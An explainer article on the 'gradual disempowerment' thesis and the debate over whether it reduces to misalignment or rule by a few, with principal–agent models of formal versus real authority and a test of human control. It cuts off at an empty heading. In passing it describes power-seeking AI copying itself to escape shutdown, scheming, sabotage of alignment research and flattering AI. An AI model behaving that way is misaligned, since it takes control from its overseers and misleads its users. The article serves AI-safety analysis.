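# Whether gradual disempowerment by AI would leave a few humans in control

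## The gradual disempowerment argument and the sceptics' alternative

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about how humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence (AI) without any AI system plotting or seizing power. AI systems would replace people one job and one decision at a time in companies, governments and the making of culture, and human influence over all three would shrink until people could no longer steer them. The idea had forerunners, but its fullest statement is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. The paper contrasts its scenario with the two that dominate discussion of AI risk: people misusing AI for cyberattacks or bioweapons, and an AI system abruptly turning on humans. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues,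 accepted a version as a position paper, a format for defending a stance, and it appeared in July 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

Critics mostly accept that ordinary people could lose influence in this way. They doubt that everyone would.

### Four terms

A principal is someone who gives a task to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. Examples of principals are a lawyer's client, a company's shareholders and a chatbot's user. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) applied these terms to AI, with humans as principals and algorithmic systems as agents. They kept the long-standing warning that agent and principal have different incentives and information, and that the principal does not specify how to do the task.

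An AI system is aligned if it does what its principal wants, and misaligned otherwise. Alignment therefore depends on who the principal is. A sales assistant aligned to the shop, for example, may steer customers towards whatever the shop most wants to sell. Misalignment also comes in degrees. A chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned high ratings in training is mildly misaligned with them. A power-seeking system tries to gain or keep influence beyond what its task needs, for instance by copying itself to a server where its developer cannot switch it off. Stories of sudden AI takeover usually assume power-seeking, but the gradual disempowerment thesis does not require it.

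Kulveit and colleagues use "aligned" for whole societies too. They call an economy aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, individually or together. Much of their argument depends on this wider sense. They hold that even if every AI system followed its instructions, the economy or state in which those systems work could drift away from human wishes, so better control of individual systems would not be enough.

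### The six claims

The argument starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures now respond to human action and broadly produce outcomes that people want, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. In the paper's example, a consumer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agronomists, hauliers and baristas, mostly looking after themselves, keep up the supply, and the consumer can pay for it by doing useful work too. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that such an economy is just, only that it serves human preferences to a fair degree.

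The second claim is that two mechanisms explain this. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, choosing one product over another, boycotting a firm or going on strike. Implicit control needs no intention. Firms and governments depend on human labour and thought, which gives whoever runs them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper traces public schooling and wider political rights partly to rulers' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a totalitarian government needs police officers, who can refuse an order. On this account, people tend to overlook implicit control because they have never seen a society without it. Duvenaud said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk at length, that "life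 can only get so bad when you're needed." The two mechanisms also depend on each other. A strike is deliberate, for example, but it has force only because the employer needs the strikers' labour.

The third claim is that both kinds of control weaken as an institution relies less on human labour and thought. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the wider ones. A calculator does the sum, for example, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI systems may come to do both, and competition would then speed up the replacement of people, because a company that keeps strict human oversight falls behind one that does not. Developers can also copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, and people stop investing in skills that they expect machines to match. People may get little warning from wages, which rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete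 in a simplified model that the paper bases on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

Governments would also depend less on citizens for taxes and policing. Once AI supplies most of the revenue, officials have less reason to invest in citizens; states that live on oil income are an early example. Once machines do the policing, there are fewer officers who could refuse an order. Elections might continue, and politicians would still sign the laws, but they would rely on AI systems for proposals, wording and knowledge of existing law.

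Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people. The fourth claim is that AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its makers know what they are making, but a maker who switches to long educational videos loses the audience. Giving each video maker an AI system aligned to them would probably just lead to better clickbait, because the market would still reward it.

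The fifth claim is that these systems depend on one another, so trouble in one spreads to the others. Firms can spend their profits on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win rules that raise their profits further. Using one institution to correct another can also move the weakness elsewhere. If the state taxes AI firms to replace people's lost wages, it no longer relies on those people's taxes, while they now rely on its payments. Redistribution would then repair the economy but leave people entirely dependent on the state's good conduct.

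Kulveit and colleagues' sixth claim is that people would end up disempowered if the economy, culture and the state all drifted together. They define disempowerment as being unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. If it went far enough, people might be unable even to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which could plausibly include extinction.

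The historical record on labour shares, taxation and tobacco firms' conduct supports the account of how institutions have worked so far, but the claims about what happens once AI can do nearly all human work are a forecast. Nobody has seen a society without implicit control, which explains why people might miss the danger but also means that no past case can test the prediction. The forecast also depends on how well people respond. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AI advisers aligned to ordinary people are "the biggest reason for hope", since they could warn their users and help them organise. He doubts that they would be enough. Everyone can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, and a government may not let its citizens have AI that helps them organise against it.

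### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper distinguishes losing influence from losing one's livelihood. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, while their share of influence shrinks. The paper describes an economy in which the share of output paid for human work falls towards zero, but people live comfortably on investments or on a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. Growth figures look excellent, but more and more of the growth goes into computing infrastructure and calculations that serve no human purpose, and people have hardly any say in this.

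In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure basic needs or freedoms even though the economy is rich by the usual measures. One way this could happen is through competition for land, energy and raw materials. AI systems would use these resources more productively than people do, so prices would rise and necessities would become unaffordable, even though entertainment may cost almost nothing.

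Duvenaud has sketched how the comfortable version could turn into the other. He expects that people who had opted out of the economy would face little pressure for a long time, living in something like luxury apartments while machine output kept doubling. That would change when growth ran into some scarce resource. Using an acre of land and sunlight to support one family might then look decadent, when the same acre could run millions of virtual beings whom the rest of society finds more deserving. He concedes that this is one of the fuzzier parts of the story, and that humans might go on collecting a small rent for ever.

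### Everyone, or everyone but a few

The paper describes the disempowerment of people in general and discusses only briefly whether a president, a majority shareholder or the head of an AI company would also lose power. Kulveit and colleagues observe that existing debate often centres on AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, citing Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. They argue that a great deal of power may instead pass to AI systems, at the expense of humans as a whole, for two reasons. AI labour may be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for humans to oversee, which would be as much a problem for an owner as for an employee. Some AI systems may also, in effect, come to own themselves. In their discussion of states, they add that politicians as well as citizens could lose control over decisions.

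Other passages of the same paper fit a different outcome, in which a ruler becomes stronger. The paper lists as one of AI's attractions for governments that machines, if the government can control them, build no independent power bases and never challenge authority out of conviction. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the most likely course is a slow weakening of people's ties to the state, followed by a coup or some new kind of cartel government that quickly completes their disempowerment.

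Chan and colleagues, including Krueger, had already described both outcomes in 2023, in a section on "collective disempowerment". In the first, power diffuses away from all humans because separate groups each have an incentive to delegate important functions to AI, and the shared risk may not be large enough to worry any single group. In the second, power concentrates in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the coding elite, a loose circle of developers, technology executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms behind everyday digital life. They discussed both as possibilities and stressed that people would have to decide to cede power, since neither the machines nor history would force them to.

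Sceptics of the 2025 paper think the second outcome is far more likely. They expect power concentration, in which most people lose influence while a small group keeps or gains it. Even if most people lost their wages and their leverage over government, a few would still own the machines, command the army and train the models, so the open question is who those few will be. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, notes he calls very rough, Tom Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the dominant states and the top AI companies could lose their power unless the AI were misaligned.

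### How much people already delegate

Both sides assume that people will hand over more and more work and decisions to AI. In software, this transfer was well under way by late 2026. Programmers propose changes to shared code through pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for storing such code. AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, can also open pull requests. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, uses the company's figures to report that agents opened more than 40% of all pull requests there in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The figure counts only proposed changes, so it doesn't show how much of the decision to accept them was also handed over.

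Evidence on decisions comes mainly from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's announcement of 17 September 2026. According to Eastmoney's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), the figure is for August, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the areas that the company measured. Anthropic's assessment of itself is weak evidence, but an outside investigation reached a similar conclusion. METR, an independent research organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's report of 5 November, which found human researchers still in control, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

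According to Anthropic figures reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, by August 2026 the agents that Anthropic's employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. The same agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give an instruction, make a decision or approve a step.

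## The argument that it reduces to misalignment or to rule by a few

Davidson accepts much of what Kulveit and colleagues claim, but he disagrees about who would be left in charge at the end. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* he does not set the case out formally, but it has roughly these steps:

1. When AI does nearly all the work, some humans will still hold formal control over capital, the state and the leading AI systems.
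2. Those humans will want to keep their control.
3. If their AI systems are aligned to them, the systems will warn them of any coming loss of control and help them prevent it. Most other people may still lose their influence, so the result is power concentration.
4. If the systems are not aligned to them, the few may lose control as well, but then the cause is misalignment, which researchers already treat as a danger.
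5. So gradual disempowerment adds no separate risk.

Davidson's reduction argument concerns the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies, some dozens of people in all. If they have solved alignment, each can ask a truthful superintelligent assistant where their present course leads. He suggests that, in the worst case, they could wait in a bunker during economic or military competition and later take charge of whatever their AI delegates had won.

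Davidson also does not count delegation as a loss in itself. People are selfish and often incompetent, so an aligned AI that made decisions for them might give them more effective control over what happens. On this view, the growing share of programming that people hand to AI agents would be a sign of disempowerment only if the results stopped being what people wanted.

### Three versions of the claim

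The claim that gradual disempowerment "reduces" to other risks could mean any of three things. The strongest version is that every coherent story of gradual disempowerment involves misaligned AI or rule by a few. Davidson makes a weaker claim, about likelihood. He grants that all humans could lose power even after the technical problem of alignment had been solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

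The claim about likelihood does not imply that the remedies for misalignment and power grabs would also prevent gradual disempowerment. Davidson describes a kind of power concentration that nobody sets out to achieve, in which a small elite lets markets and cultural change take their course and everyone else loses influence. Safeguards against coups would not prevent this, because nobody would be plotting one. He agrees that researchers should study economic and political systems as well as individual AI models, and should ask whether society will choose to make AI truthful and to give ordinary people AI that represents them.

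He would still leave most of this work for later, because a gradual process gives people time to study it and to use powerful AI against it, whereas an AI takeover or a coup may not be visible until it is too late to respond. This assumes that people will still have the means to respond once the problem is clear. Kulveit and colleagues expect those means, such as strikes and officials' power to refuse orders, to weaken during the process.

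### Objections under the original paper

Other researchers raised similar doubts in the online comments on the original paper, and several of its authors answered. Fabien Roger, who works on AI safety, thought that the paper described dynamics likely to produce "scary power concentration" rather than the disempowerment of everyone. He expected three conditions to hold:

- Developers who want to stop their AI systems from lying egregiously or tampering with measurements will find it easy to do so.
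- No powerful society will give highly productive AI systems strong property rights before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
- No war that could destroy humanity will look like a good idea to anyone in a position to start it.

Roger argued that if these conditions hold, owners will know what their AI systems are doing and can redirect them, and politicians can change a system whose results are obviously bad. If one fails, he argued, the outcome would be catastrophic in many scenarios besides the paper's. He therefore thought it might be better to work on the conditions directly than on anything more "systemic", which is a version of the claim that gradual disempowerment needs no separate remedies.

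Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper, mostly agreed with the three conditions, but he could still picture serious disempowerment without any of them failing completely. He expected the limit on AI property rights to weaken first. He also doubted that owners understand much even now. He had little sense of what his own shares were doing, and he had the impression that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies. Roger answered that companies nonetheless serve their shareholders fairly well, which is why people keep buying shares.

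Roger then asked for one simple story, even a caricature, in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems that pursue values no human endorses. The remaining humans would slowly starve, and no shareholder, dictator or corrupt politician would come out on top. He could not see how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why no politician would win office by promising to feed people instead of building golden statues to AI gods. Douglas had meanwhile given a different reason for caring about gradual disempowerment. He thinks it makes an AI takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does. If he is right, gradual disempowerment would be one cause of some disasters that look like plain misalignment.

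Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected that the problem would largely disappear if developers could cheaply align each AI system to the person it works for. Humans own the capital at the start. If every owner has a capable AI representative, it can copy any strategy a rival uses to gain influence, so owners should on average keep their initial share, even without cooperating. He did worry about some humans using AI to gain far more power than others, but thought this called for different measures from those the paper proposes.

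David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, replied with a simple model. Two teams of humans and AI compete, and the more powerful team survives each week. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that the humans must stay in charge. Krueger predicted that Team A would survive and that its humans would lose control.

Greenblatt answered with some arithmetic. Suppose that the winner takes everything and that B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment is already solved, B's AI can compete just as hard as A's and still defer to humans about how to use the winnings, so B wins almost half the time. If alignment is not solved, suppose that B stops for a month to work on it and has a 50% chance of success. B then needs a lead of more than one month, which it has in two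 sixths of cases, and its chance of winning with aligned AI is

$$\frac{2}{6}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{6},$$

a third of what it was. Greenblatt accepted that this is a serious loss, but he put it down to B's failure to align its AI and to A's indifference about human control, and he saw nothing in it that needed the name gradual disempowerment.

He invented the numbers for illustration, and they are useful mainly for showing where the two disagree. Greenblatt thinks a team spends resources on alignment once, while Krueger expects it to keep spending them, since even an aligned system needs expensive checks before anyone can responsibly trust it, and a team that skips the checks moves ahead. If B had to win three such races in a row with the same delay in each, its chance would fall from one in six to one in 216, compared with one in eight if it had no delay. So the claim that the problem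 disappears if alignment takes few resources depends on whether this stays true for each new generation of AI, including the work of proving that it is aligned.

### What counts as misaligned

The reduction argument divides AI systems into aligned and misaligned ones, so its force depends on what alignment requires. In the comments on *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Kulveit complained that Davidson had not specified this. In an ordinary sense, he wrote, an aligned system does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. Kulveit denied that the convincing versions of his thesis need misalignment in this sense. He granted that his thesis needs misalignment in a far more demanding sense, where an aligned system would do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. But almost any bad future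 would count as misalignment in that sense, so we would learn very little from the reduction argument.

Davidson chose the ordinary sense of alignment and still disagreed. If AI met Kulveit's standard, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he now worries about power-seeking AI. Krueger thought that even the ordinary sense made the argument too easy, because today's systems are not aligned in that sense either. If he is right, a story that "relies on misalignment" assumes only that AI stays roughly as it is.

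Kulveit also objects that Davidson's argument assumes AI systems are aligned to particular people. Companies and governments deploy most of these systems, and Kulveit expects them to serve the institution rather than whoever nominally heads it. An AI that serves the government in general is doing what its principal, the government, wants, yet every human in it may end up rubber-stamping the AI's decisions. Aligning the AI to the president personally would avoid this but would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to resist.

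Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't foresee this and change the system's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue its stated purposes, such as protecting its people. The first question is partly about whether a formal right to change a system gives someone real power over it, which the next section discusses. In the exchange with Greenblatt, the authors' side gave one answer to the second. In this scenario, a government deploys an AI slightly more capable than humans, and rival factions fight over whether its governing instructions should make it care about world peace or domestic interests. The AI ends up with muddled instructions that favour the growth of one power structure, while most people lose their influence for good.

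Greenblatt conceded that aligning an AI to a seriously wrong target, for example because of infighting, could cause an existential problem. This could still be called misalignment, since the system is misaligned with humanity. But if the system is doing exactly what its instructions require, better techniques for making AI follow instructions would not help. The remedy would have to address who writes the instructions and how they settle their disagreements.

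Krueger also questioned whether the few would want to keep control for ever. Someone might accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over their domain and does what it wants with it. The more people accept such terms, the more pressure others face to do the same, because those who refuse may not last long enough to benefit from their patience. Davidson suspected that this was misalignment again, since the owner could have handed over to an AI that represented their interests. Krueger insisted that it was not, because the AI does what its owner asked, and the owner prefers present advantage to control after their death. He feared that people would knowingly build power-seeking systems and hand power to them even when they could build safer ones.

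This only partly challenges the premise that the few want to keep their control. It explains why an owner might give up influence over the distant future, but not why one would choose an indifferent heir if a loyal one performed as well. Krueger, however, expects steep trade-offs between safety and performance, so competition could stop people from using a solution to alignment that already exists.

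### Good advice and unwise clients

Steven Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, raised a problem that would remain even if every AI were aligned to one person and gave excellent advice. Under what he calls a law of conservation of wisdom, an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not create new wisdom. If an AI became known for talking religious fundamentalists out of their faith, fundamentalists would not use it. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would harm Venezuela, but he either did not ask or did not listen. Byrnes saw no reason to expect an AI adviser would have done better.

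Byrnes's most detailed example is the United States government's restrictions on COVID testing early in the pandemic. He suggested that junior officials would ask an AI for the standard procedure, and senior ones would ask which decision was least likely to embarrass them. The AI could answer both questions perfectly and testing would still be illegal. If an official asked directly whether to make testing illegal, the AI might well reply that this would be absurd, but anyone willing to ask that question already knew the answer.

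Byrnes argued more generally that someone's ruin, even after every chance to change course, doesn't show that their AI was misaligned, because one person's preferences can conflict. Someone may want to survive, and also want not to question a cherished belief or upset colleagues. An AI that respects the second wish can be following that person's preferences until disaster happens. Developers could build systems that give more weight to considered preferences than to passing ones, but then the wisdom would come from the developers, and the systems would steer their users by design. Byrnes called his thoughts on this unsettled and also gave the optimistic replies.

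Greenblatt replied that not everyone has to listen. Some shareholders, board members and officials will ask whether a change would reduce their power, because they have an obvious interest in the answer, and he could not believe that very powerful people would fail to ask at all before their own organisations had deluded them. Another commenter accepted that if only 1% of people took good advice, human influence over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but thought this would be a one-time loss rather than a total one. Byrnes answered that people ignoring good advice might be enough to sink a treaty. If half the decision-makers let their AI negotiate an end to a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

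Kulveit doubted that officials would get usable advice even if they asked. He imagined a government AI that confirms the country is on a path to disempowerment and needs massive reform. The AI then offers some mental health tips but says it cannot help with reform, because advice on destabilising the government would be illegal and other government systems are watching it.

These objections do not show that the few would lose everything. An AI adviser that foresaw a ruler's death could give a simple warning, and few rulers would ignore it. A slow loss of influence is harder to warn about. Davidson accepted something like this distinction, allowing that AI advisers might not sufficiently warn people of relative disempowerment, or of a future much worse than it could have been, even if they would warn of everyone dying.

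### Davidson's best case for the thesis

Many of these possibilities involve changes in what people want, and Davidson at first doubted that AI would cause such changes against human interests. He reasoned that AI systems might produce most culture, but humans would still have the money and therefore decide what sells. People whose habits harmed them would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who did well. Kulveit objected that this treats preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He gave the example of anonymous Twitter accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power, which he believed influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson found the comparison interesting but pointed out that the AI systems producing culture would have human owners.

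He then tried to build the strongest version of the thesis, and his story comes closer than anything else in these exchanges to what Roger asked for. He assumed that AI systems are aligned well enough not to seek power, but not well enough to serve their principals faithfully. He called this an intermediate level of misalignment and likened it to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "going out with a whimper" scenario.

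In this story, about 20 leading AI companies operate across several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for particular markets. The most competitive AI systems spend some of their effort on their own ends. People who use these systems get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify using them. They come to think it is fine for an AI to make paperclips if it wants to. Some embrace successionism, the view that AI may rightly replace humanity. Others claim not to care what happens in 20 years.

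Most people then prefer AI that plays down the danger. Developers do less research on what people are losing, because the findings make the companies look bad, and some stop offering AI that is truthful on certain topics. Governments adopt whatever narrative justifies rapid deployment. A minority who want the truth see what is happening, but they're reluctant to start AI companies, and those who do tend to absorb the beliefs that come with success. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that give them less than 1% of the value and divert the rest to other ends.

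The powerful don't stop gradual disempowerment because there are hundreds of them, they distrust one another, and they believe nothing is going wrong. They also don't expect to die, so they have only a weak selfish reason to act. Davidson found it harder to believe a version in which everyone dies, because people would see that coming and try hard to prevent it.

Davidson called this threat coherent but thought it unlikely. He argued that beliefs usually change so radically only when an older generation dies off, which would not happen with the lifespans he expects. He also expected power to be more concentrated than in his story, which would make agreement easier. A commenter on *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* replied to the first point that older people lose influence long before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the institutions that shape culture. The commenter compared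 this with what the paper predicts will happen to almost everyone.

Davidson also looked for a way the thesis could hold even if alignment were solved. In his scenario, companies can build truthful AI but find that customers prefer to be flattered. They sell flattering AI, and because they don't want to admit this even to themselves, their own staff lose access to a truthful version. Governments, too, want AI that approves of their motives. Nobody gets a warning, though every developer could have built an AI that gave one. A few truth-seekers might protect their own wealth, but they would control less than 1% of the world's wealth and would be outvoted on how to use the rest.

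He found this more convincing than he had expected, though he thought market pressure against truth was unlikely to be so strong. AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check it, and that accuracy might carry over to questions they cannot check. Companies could also keep truthful models for internal use. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the scenario unlikely. But if it did happen, it would not be misalignment in Kulveit's ordinary sense, because the systems would be doing what their sellers and users want, and it need not end in rule by a few.

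### Whether middling alignment would last

Davidson's main argument against the story with partly aligned AI is that partial alignment may not be stable. He expects people to set millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human, to work on alignment for as long as the gradual process takes, which could be years. If the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress, they will make their successors better aligned, and those successors will do better research. If they are too badly aligned to make progress, anyone defending the story has to explain why people do not notice.

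One explanation is that the systems are secretly sabotaging the work, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. Davidson also considers systems that care only about earning the reward for each task. They have no interest in solving alignment, but once rewarded they also have no reason to hide what they did, so he thinks people would probably notice and try to fix it. Neither possibility looks like one in which AI stays only somewhat misaligned for decades.

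This would be a strong argument if alignment were a single problem that became easier with more research. Davidson gives reasons to doubt that. Alignment may become harder as systems grow more intelligent and take on more complex work, because it may be difficult to work out what people would want, on reflection, in matters they cannot follow. In his story, a shrinking share of the world's effort also goes into the problem. The systems would solve alignment only if someone assigned them to it and could tell a good solution from a bad one.

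The argument also leaves open whether people would do what they are able to do. If Krueger is right that the best-aligned systems will be slower or more expensive, firms could have a solution to misalignment and still use less aligned systems. Davidson allows for this possibility. He thinks the gradual disempowerment thesis is most useful if intermediate misalignment persists after all, or if people solve the technical problem but do not choose to make AI truthful and loyal to human interests.

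### The probabilities that participants give

None of the participants derived their probabilities from data, so the figures are opinions. Davidson's ten-to-one ratio covers only the case in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved. He gave no figure for the intermediate case, which he found distinctive and perhaps plausible. Roger thought there was about a 20% chance that AI capable of replacing humans would scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers. He thought there was perhaps a further 10% chance of systems that lie egregiously or tamper with measurements without scheming, even when developers make some effort to prevent it.

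Another commenter under the original paper estimated a probability of about 40% for something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy taken together, and about 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AI after precautions. The 40% does not help settle the dispute, because it combines the outcomes that Davidson wants to separate.

Even Davidson's own ratio leaves a substantial risk, since someone who put the chance of extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe at 40% would have to put the remaining case at about 4%. Krueger objected that Davidson set the wrong standard in the summary of *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* by comparing the thesis with the most plausible risks, when it only had to be plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson agreed that this was fair and edited the summary to qualify his claim.

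## What it takes for a person to be in control

Davidson expects presidents, owners and chief executives to stay in charge partly because they would keep their positions. A position gives its holder the right to decide, but someone else may make the decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide that comes from ownership, a contract or the law, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders outrank the board of directors and the board outranks the top executives, but each often approves whatever the level below proposes. In Aghion and Tirole's view, the president of a country really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

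A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping and treat it as the sensible choice for a boss who would otherwise have to guess. They say the subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

### What a ruler gains by signing

In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look alike at first. Each of them may or may not find out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the agent finds out, he proposes his favourite and she signs. Her expected payoff is

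$$E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha\,B - \text{cost}.$$

Here $B$ is what she gains from her favourite project, $E$ is the chance that she learns enough to pick it, and $e$ is the chance that the agent learns enough to pick his. His favourite project is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree. The cost is the effort she spends on learning. If neither learns anything, they do nothing and gain nothing.

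Suppose that the principal is a ruler who understands one matter in 20, and the agent is an AI system that understands 19 in 20, so $E = 0.05$ and $e = 0.95$. The ruler decides 5% of cases. The AI decides $0.95 \times 0.95$, or about 90%, and nothing happens in the rest. If $\alpha = 0.9$, the ruler's payoff before costs is

$$0.05B + 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.9B \approx 0.86B.$$

If $\alpha = 0.3$, it is about $0.32B$. The AI decides equally often in both cases, so the share of decisions a ruler hands over doesn't show how well the ruler is doing. To do as well as the other ruler, the one with the poorly matched AI would have to understand about 81% of matters instead of 5%.

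Even so, that ruler has good reason to keep signing, because ignoring the AI and acting alone would yield only $0.05B$, less than a sixth of what signing yields. Someone can therefore give up nearly all real authority through a series of sensible choices.

The model also shows how the habit of signing grows. Raising $E$ is worth $(1-\alpha e)B$ per unit, or $0.145B$ with the well-matched AI and $0.715B$ with the poorly matched one. A ruler who trusts the AI therefore has about a fifth as much incentive to check it. That is harmless if the trust is correct, but Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal knows $\alpha$, and a ruler may not. A ruler who believes that $\alpha$ is 0.9 when it is 0.3 will check as little as one who has a good AI, and so will be less likely to discover the mistake.

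In the basic model, the agent's favourite project also never harms the principal. Suppose instead that one proposal in a hundred hides a disaster that would make the ruler lose $100B$. Approving everything would then lead to an average loss of about $0.9B$, which is more than even the well-matched AI brings in. Aghion and Tirole find that when one project is harmful, a principal who knows nothing about the projects can still use her formal authority by refusing to sign until the agent gives her information that rules the harmful one out. This only works with hard information, which she can verify for herself. If she has to take the agent's word, refusing to sign gets her nothing. So a ruler who understands very little could still have some control over AI, provided that the AI can produce evidence she can check.

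A person in control also needs enough time to make decisions. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates. Their example is company directors who wait for the annual report and then have time only to approve it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same problem for AI when it discusses how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. Krueger expects competition to make the problem much worse. Once AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, he wrote, it will be "organizational suicide" to give people hours or weeks to reach an informed decision.

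In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent works harder when the boss interferes less, because he is more likely to get his own way, so the boss can gain by interfering less. This may not hold for an AI system, whose diligence depends on how its developers trained it. If they can build one that prepares its proposals just as carefully however often people overrule it, the ruler would lose only time by interfering.

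### A test of control

Whether someone is in control of a matter comes down to three questions:

- If the person ordered something different, would the outcome change?
- If a different order were worth giving, would the person find out in time?
- If others refused to carry out the order, could the person enforce it?

The distinction between obedience and enforcement goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. According to *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), Weber separated the chance that people will obey a command from the chance that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, and neither follows from the formal right to give the command. If everyone obeys an official out of habit, nobody knows whether the official could enforce a command until someone refuses.

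Researchers who study human oversight of AI propose similar conditions. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person oversees a system effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power covers obedience and enforcement. Epistemic access is knowledge of the situation, which according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes the system's state, the possible interventions and their consequences. Self-control and fitting intentions concern whether someone uses control well. A ruler who could learn the truth but prefers flattery has control but uses it badly, much like the officials in Byrnes's examples who never ask the right question.

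The table applies the three questions to five people who all have some formal authority.

| Person | Would a different order change the outcome? | Would the person learn that it was worth giving? | Could the person enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional monarch | No: ministers decide, and the monarch signs by convention | Yes: ministers brief the monarch | No: others control the money and the army |
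| Child heir with regents | Only in small things | No: the regents choose what the child hears | Not before coming of age |
| Absentee majority shareholder | Yes, by replacing the board | Rarely: the managers write the reports | Yes, while courts uphold the shareholder's rights |
| Chief executive who signs whatever arrives | Yes | Seldom: whoever wants the signature also writes the briefing | Yes, by dismissing people who refuse |
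| Dictator with truthful advisers | Yes | Yes, if they also volunteer what he doesn't ask about | Only while the armed forces obey |

The chief executive could stop almost anything but doesn't know what to stop. She can fix that with some reading, which makes her problem much easier to solve than that of the monarch, who may know exactly what is wrong with a bill but can't stop it. Even occasional checks can help a lot. If she examines one proposal in 20, chosen at random, a manager who sends her ten bad ones has a 40% chance of getting caught. Aghion and Tirole point out that closer checking does make agents behave better where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement.

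Random checks only help someone who can recognise a bad proposal, and the child heir would struggle to tell whether regents were governing well or badly in the child's name. A regency ends when the child grows up, but if AI systems kept improving, the people they worked for might never catch up, and every owner or president could remain in the child's position permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that routine human approval of AI decisions offers limited protection if reviewers lack adequate information, competence, time or a practical ability to refuse.

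The dictator comes closest to passing the whole test, which is why sceptics' arguments so often feature someone like him. He is most likely to fail because of his army, since palace guards have sometimes ended up ruling the rulers they protected. If he passes, humanity as a whole has kept control in one important sense. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines disenfranchisement as the loss of human influence over how civilisation develops, and by that definition a single dictator's whims would count as human influence. Bales distinguishes disenfranchisement from living under someone else's illegitimate power and from losing the ability to build a good life for oneself. Eight billion people under one dictator could suffer both without humanity being disenfranchised.

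The test is harder to apply to large groups. David Manheim, commenting on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, a 2025 post by GideonF, complained that people who write about disempowerment don't define the control we have now. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a company to switch off a data centre, he wrote, they could not reliably make it happen, and even a supermajority could not do it quickly. Another commenter replied that a supermajority of American voters who cared a lot about something could probably get Congress to pass a law. Both seem right. Voters have slow and partial control today, so the question is whether they would keep it.

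### The British crown

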